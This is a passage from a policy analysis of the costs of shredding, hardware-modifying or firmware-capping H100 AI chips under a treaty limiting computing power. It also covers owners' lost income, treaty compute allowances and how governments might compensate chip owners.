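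If removing three stacks ruined 27 percent of chips, as in the earlier example, the cost per surviving chip would be about $3,200, nearly as much as the $3,400 it might earn. A chip rented at the lower rate would lose money. Shredding also requires someone to take the chip out of its server and check its serial number, but then takes only a few minutes in a machine. Unless removal proves much cheaper or rents much higher, shredding these chips would be just as good for governments.

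Removing the NVLink switch trays from a 72-chip rack takes about 18 hours of work, or 15 minutes per chip. That costs perhaps $25 per chip and saves at least $6,700 of its value. A firmware cap costs even less to install. Both methods are clearly cheaper than destruction, but owners can restore the trays in days and can remove the cap as soon as someone supplies unlocked firmware.

Owners also lose about $36 a day in income, after running costs, while an H100 sits idle, so a month in a conversion queue would cost them about $1,100 per chip. *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, by HOBI, a company that disposes of old computer equipment, advises owners to resell quickly because stored chips lose value.

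A limit on total computing power changes the comparison, because each converted chip uses up part of the owner's allowance. Suppose a treaty counts a converted H100 as 0.235 of a full one, as in the earlier example in which an owner could restore a tenth of the stock. For the same allowance, the owner could shred the converted chips and keep 0.235 of an unmodified H100 for each one, worth about 0.235 × $44,000 = $10,300. Conversion pays only if the converted chip is worth more than that:

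share of value kept > share of an H100 that the treaty counts

An H100 with two memory stacks fails this test at every rent considered here. A chip with slow arithmetic and full memory might pass, since the H20 sold for about 40 percent of the H100's price. But if only firmware limited its arithmetic, other governments would count the chip at nearly full strength, and the owner would do better to keep a smaller number of unmodified chips instead.

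Governments may also have to compensate private owners, and the amount depends on how they value a chip. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) distinguishes what a chip cost, what it earns for its owner, what a buyer would pay and what the same computing power would cost today. Zeoli puts the full price of an H100 bought in 2023, with its share of the server and network, at $40,000. After three years of a six-year life, it would be worth $20,000 in its owner's accounts. An owner paid that amount would record no loss, but would lose more than $30,000 of expected income if rents followed the path above. Rajgopal also warns that specialised equipment can resell for far less than it is worth to its current user, because nobody else needs it. The same would probably be true of converted chips, so a government that paid only the resale price would give owners a strong reason to hide their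 chips before conversion began.
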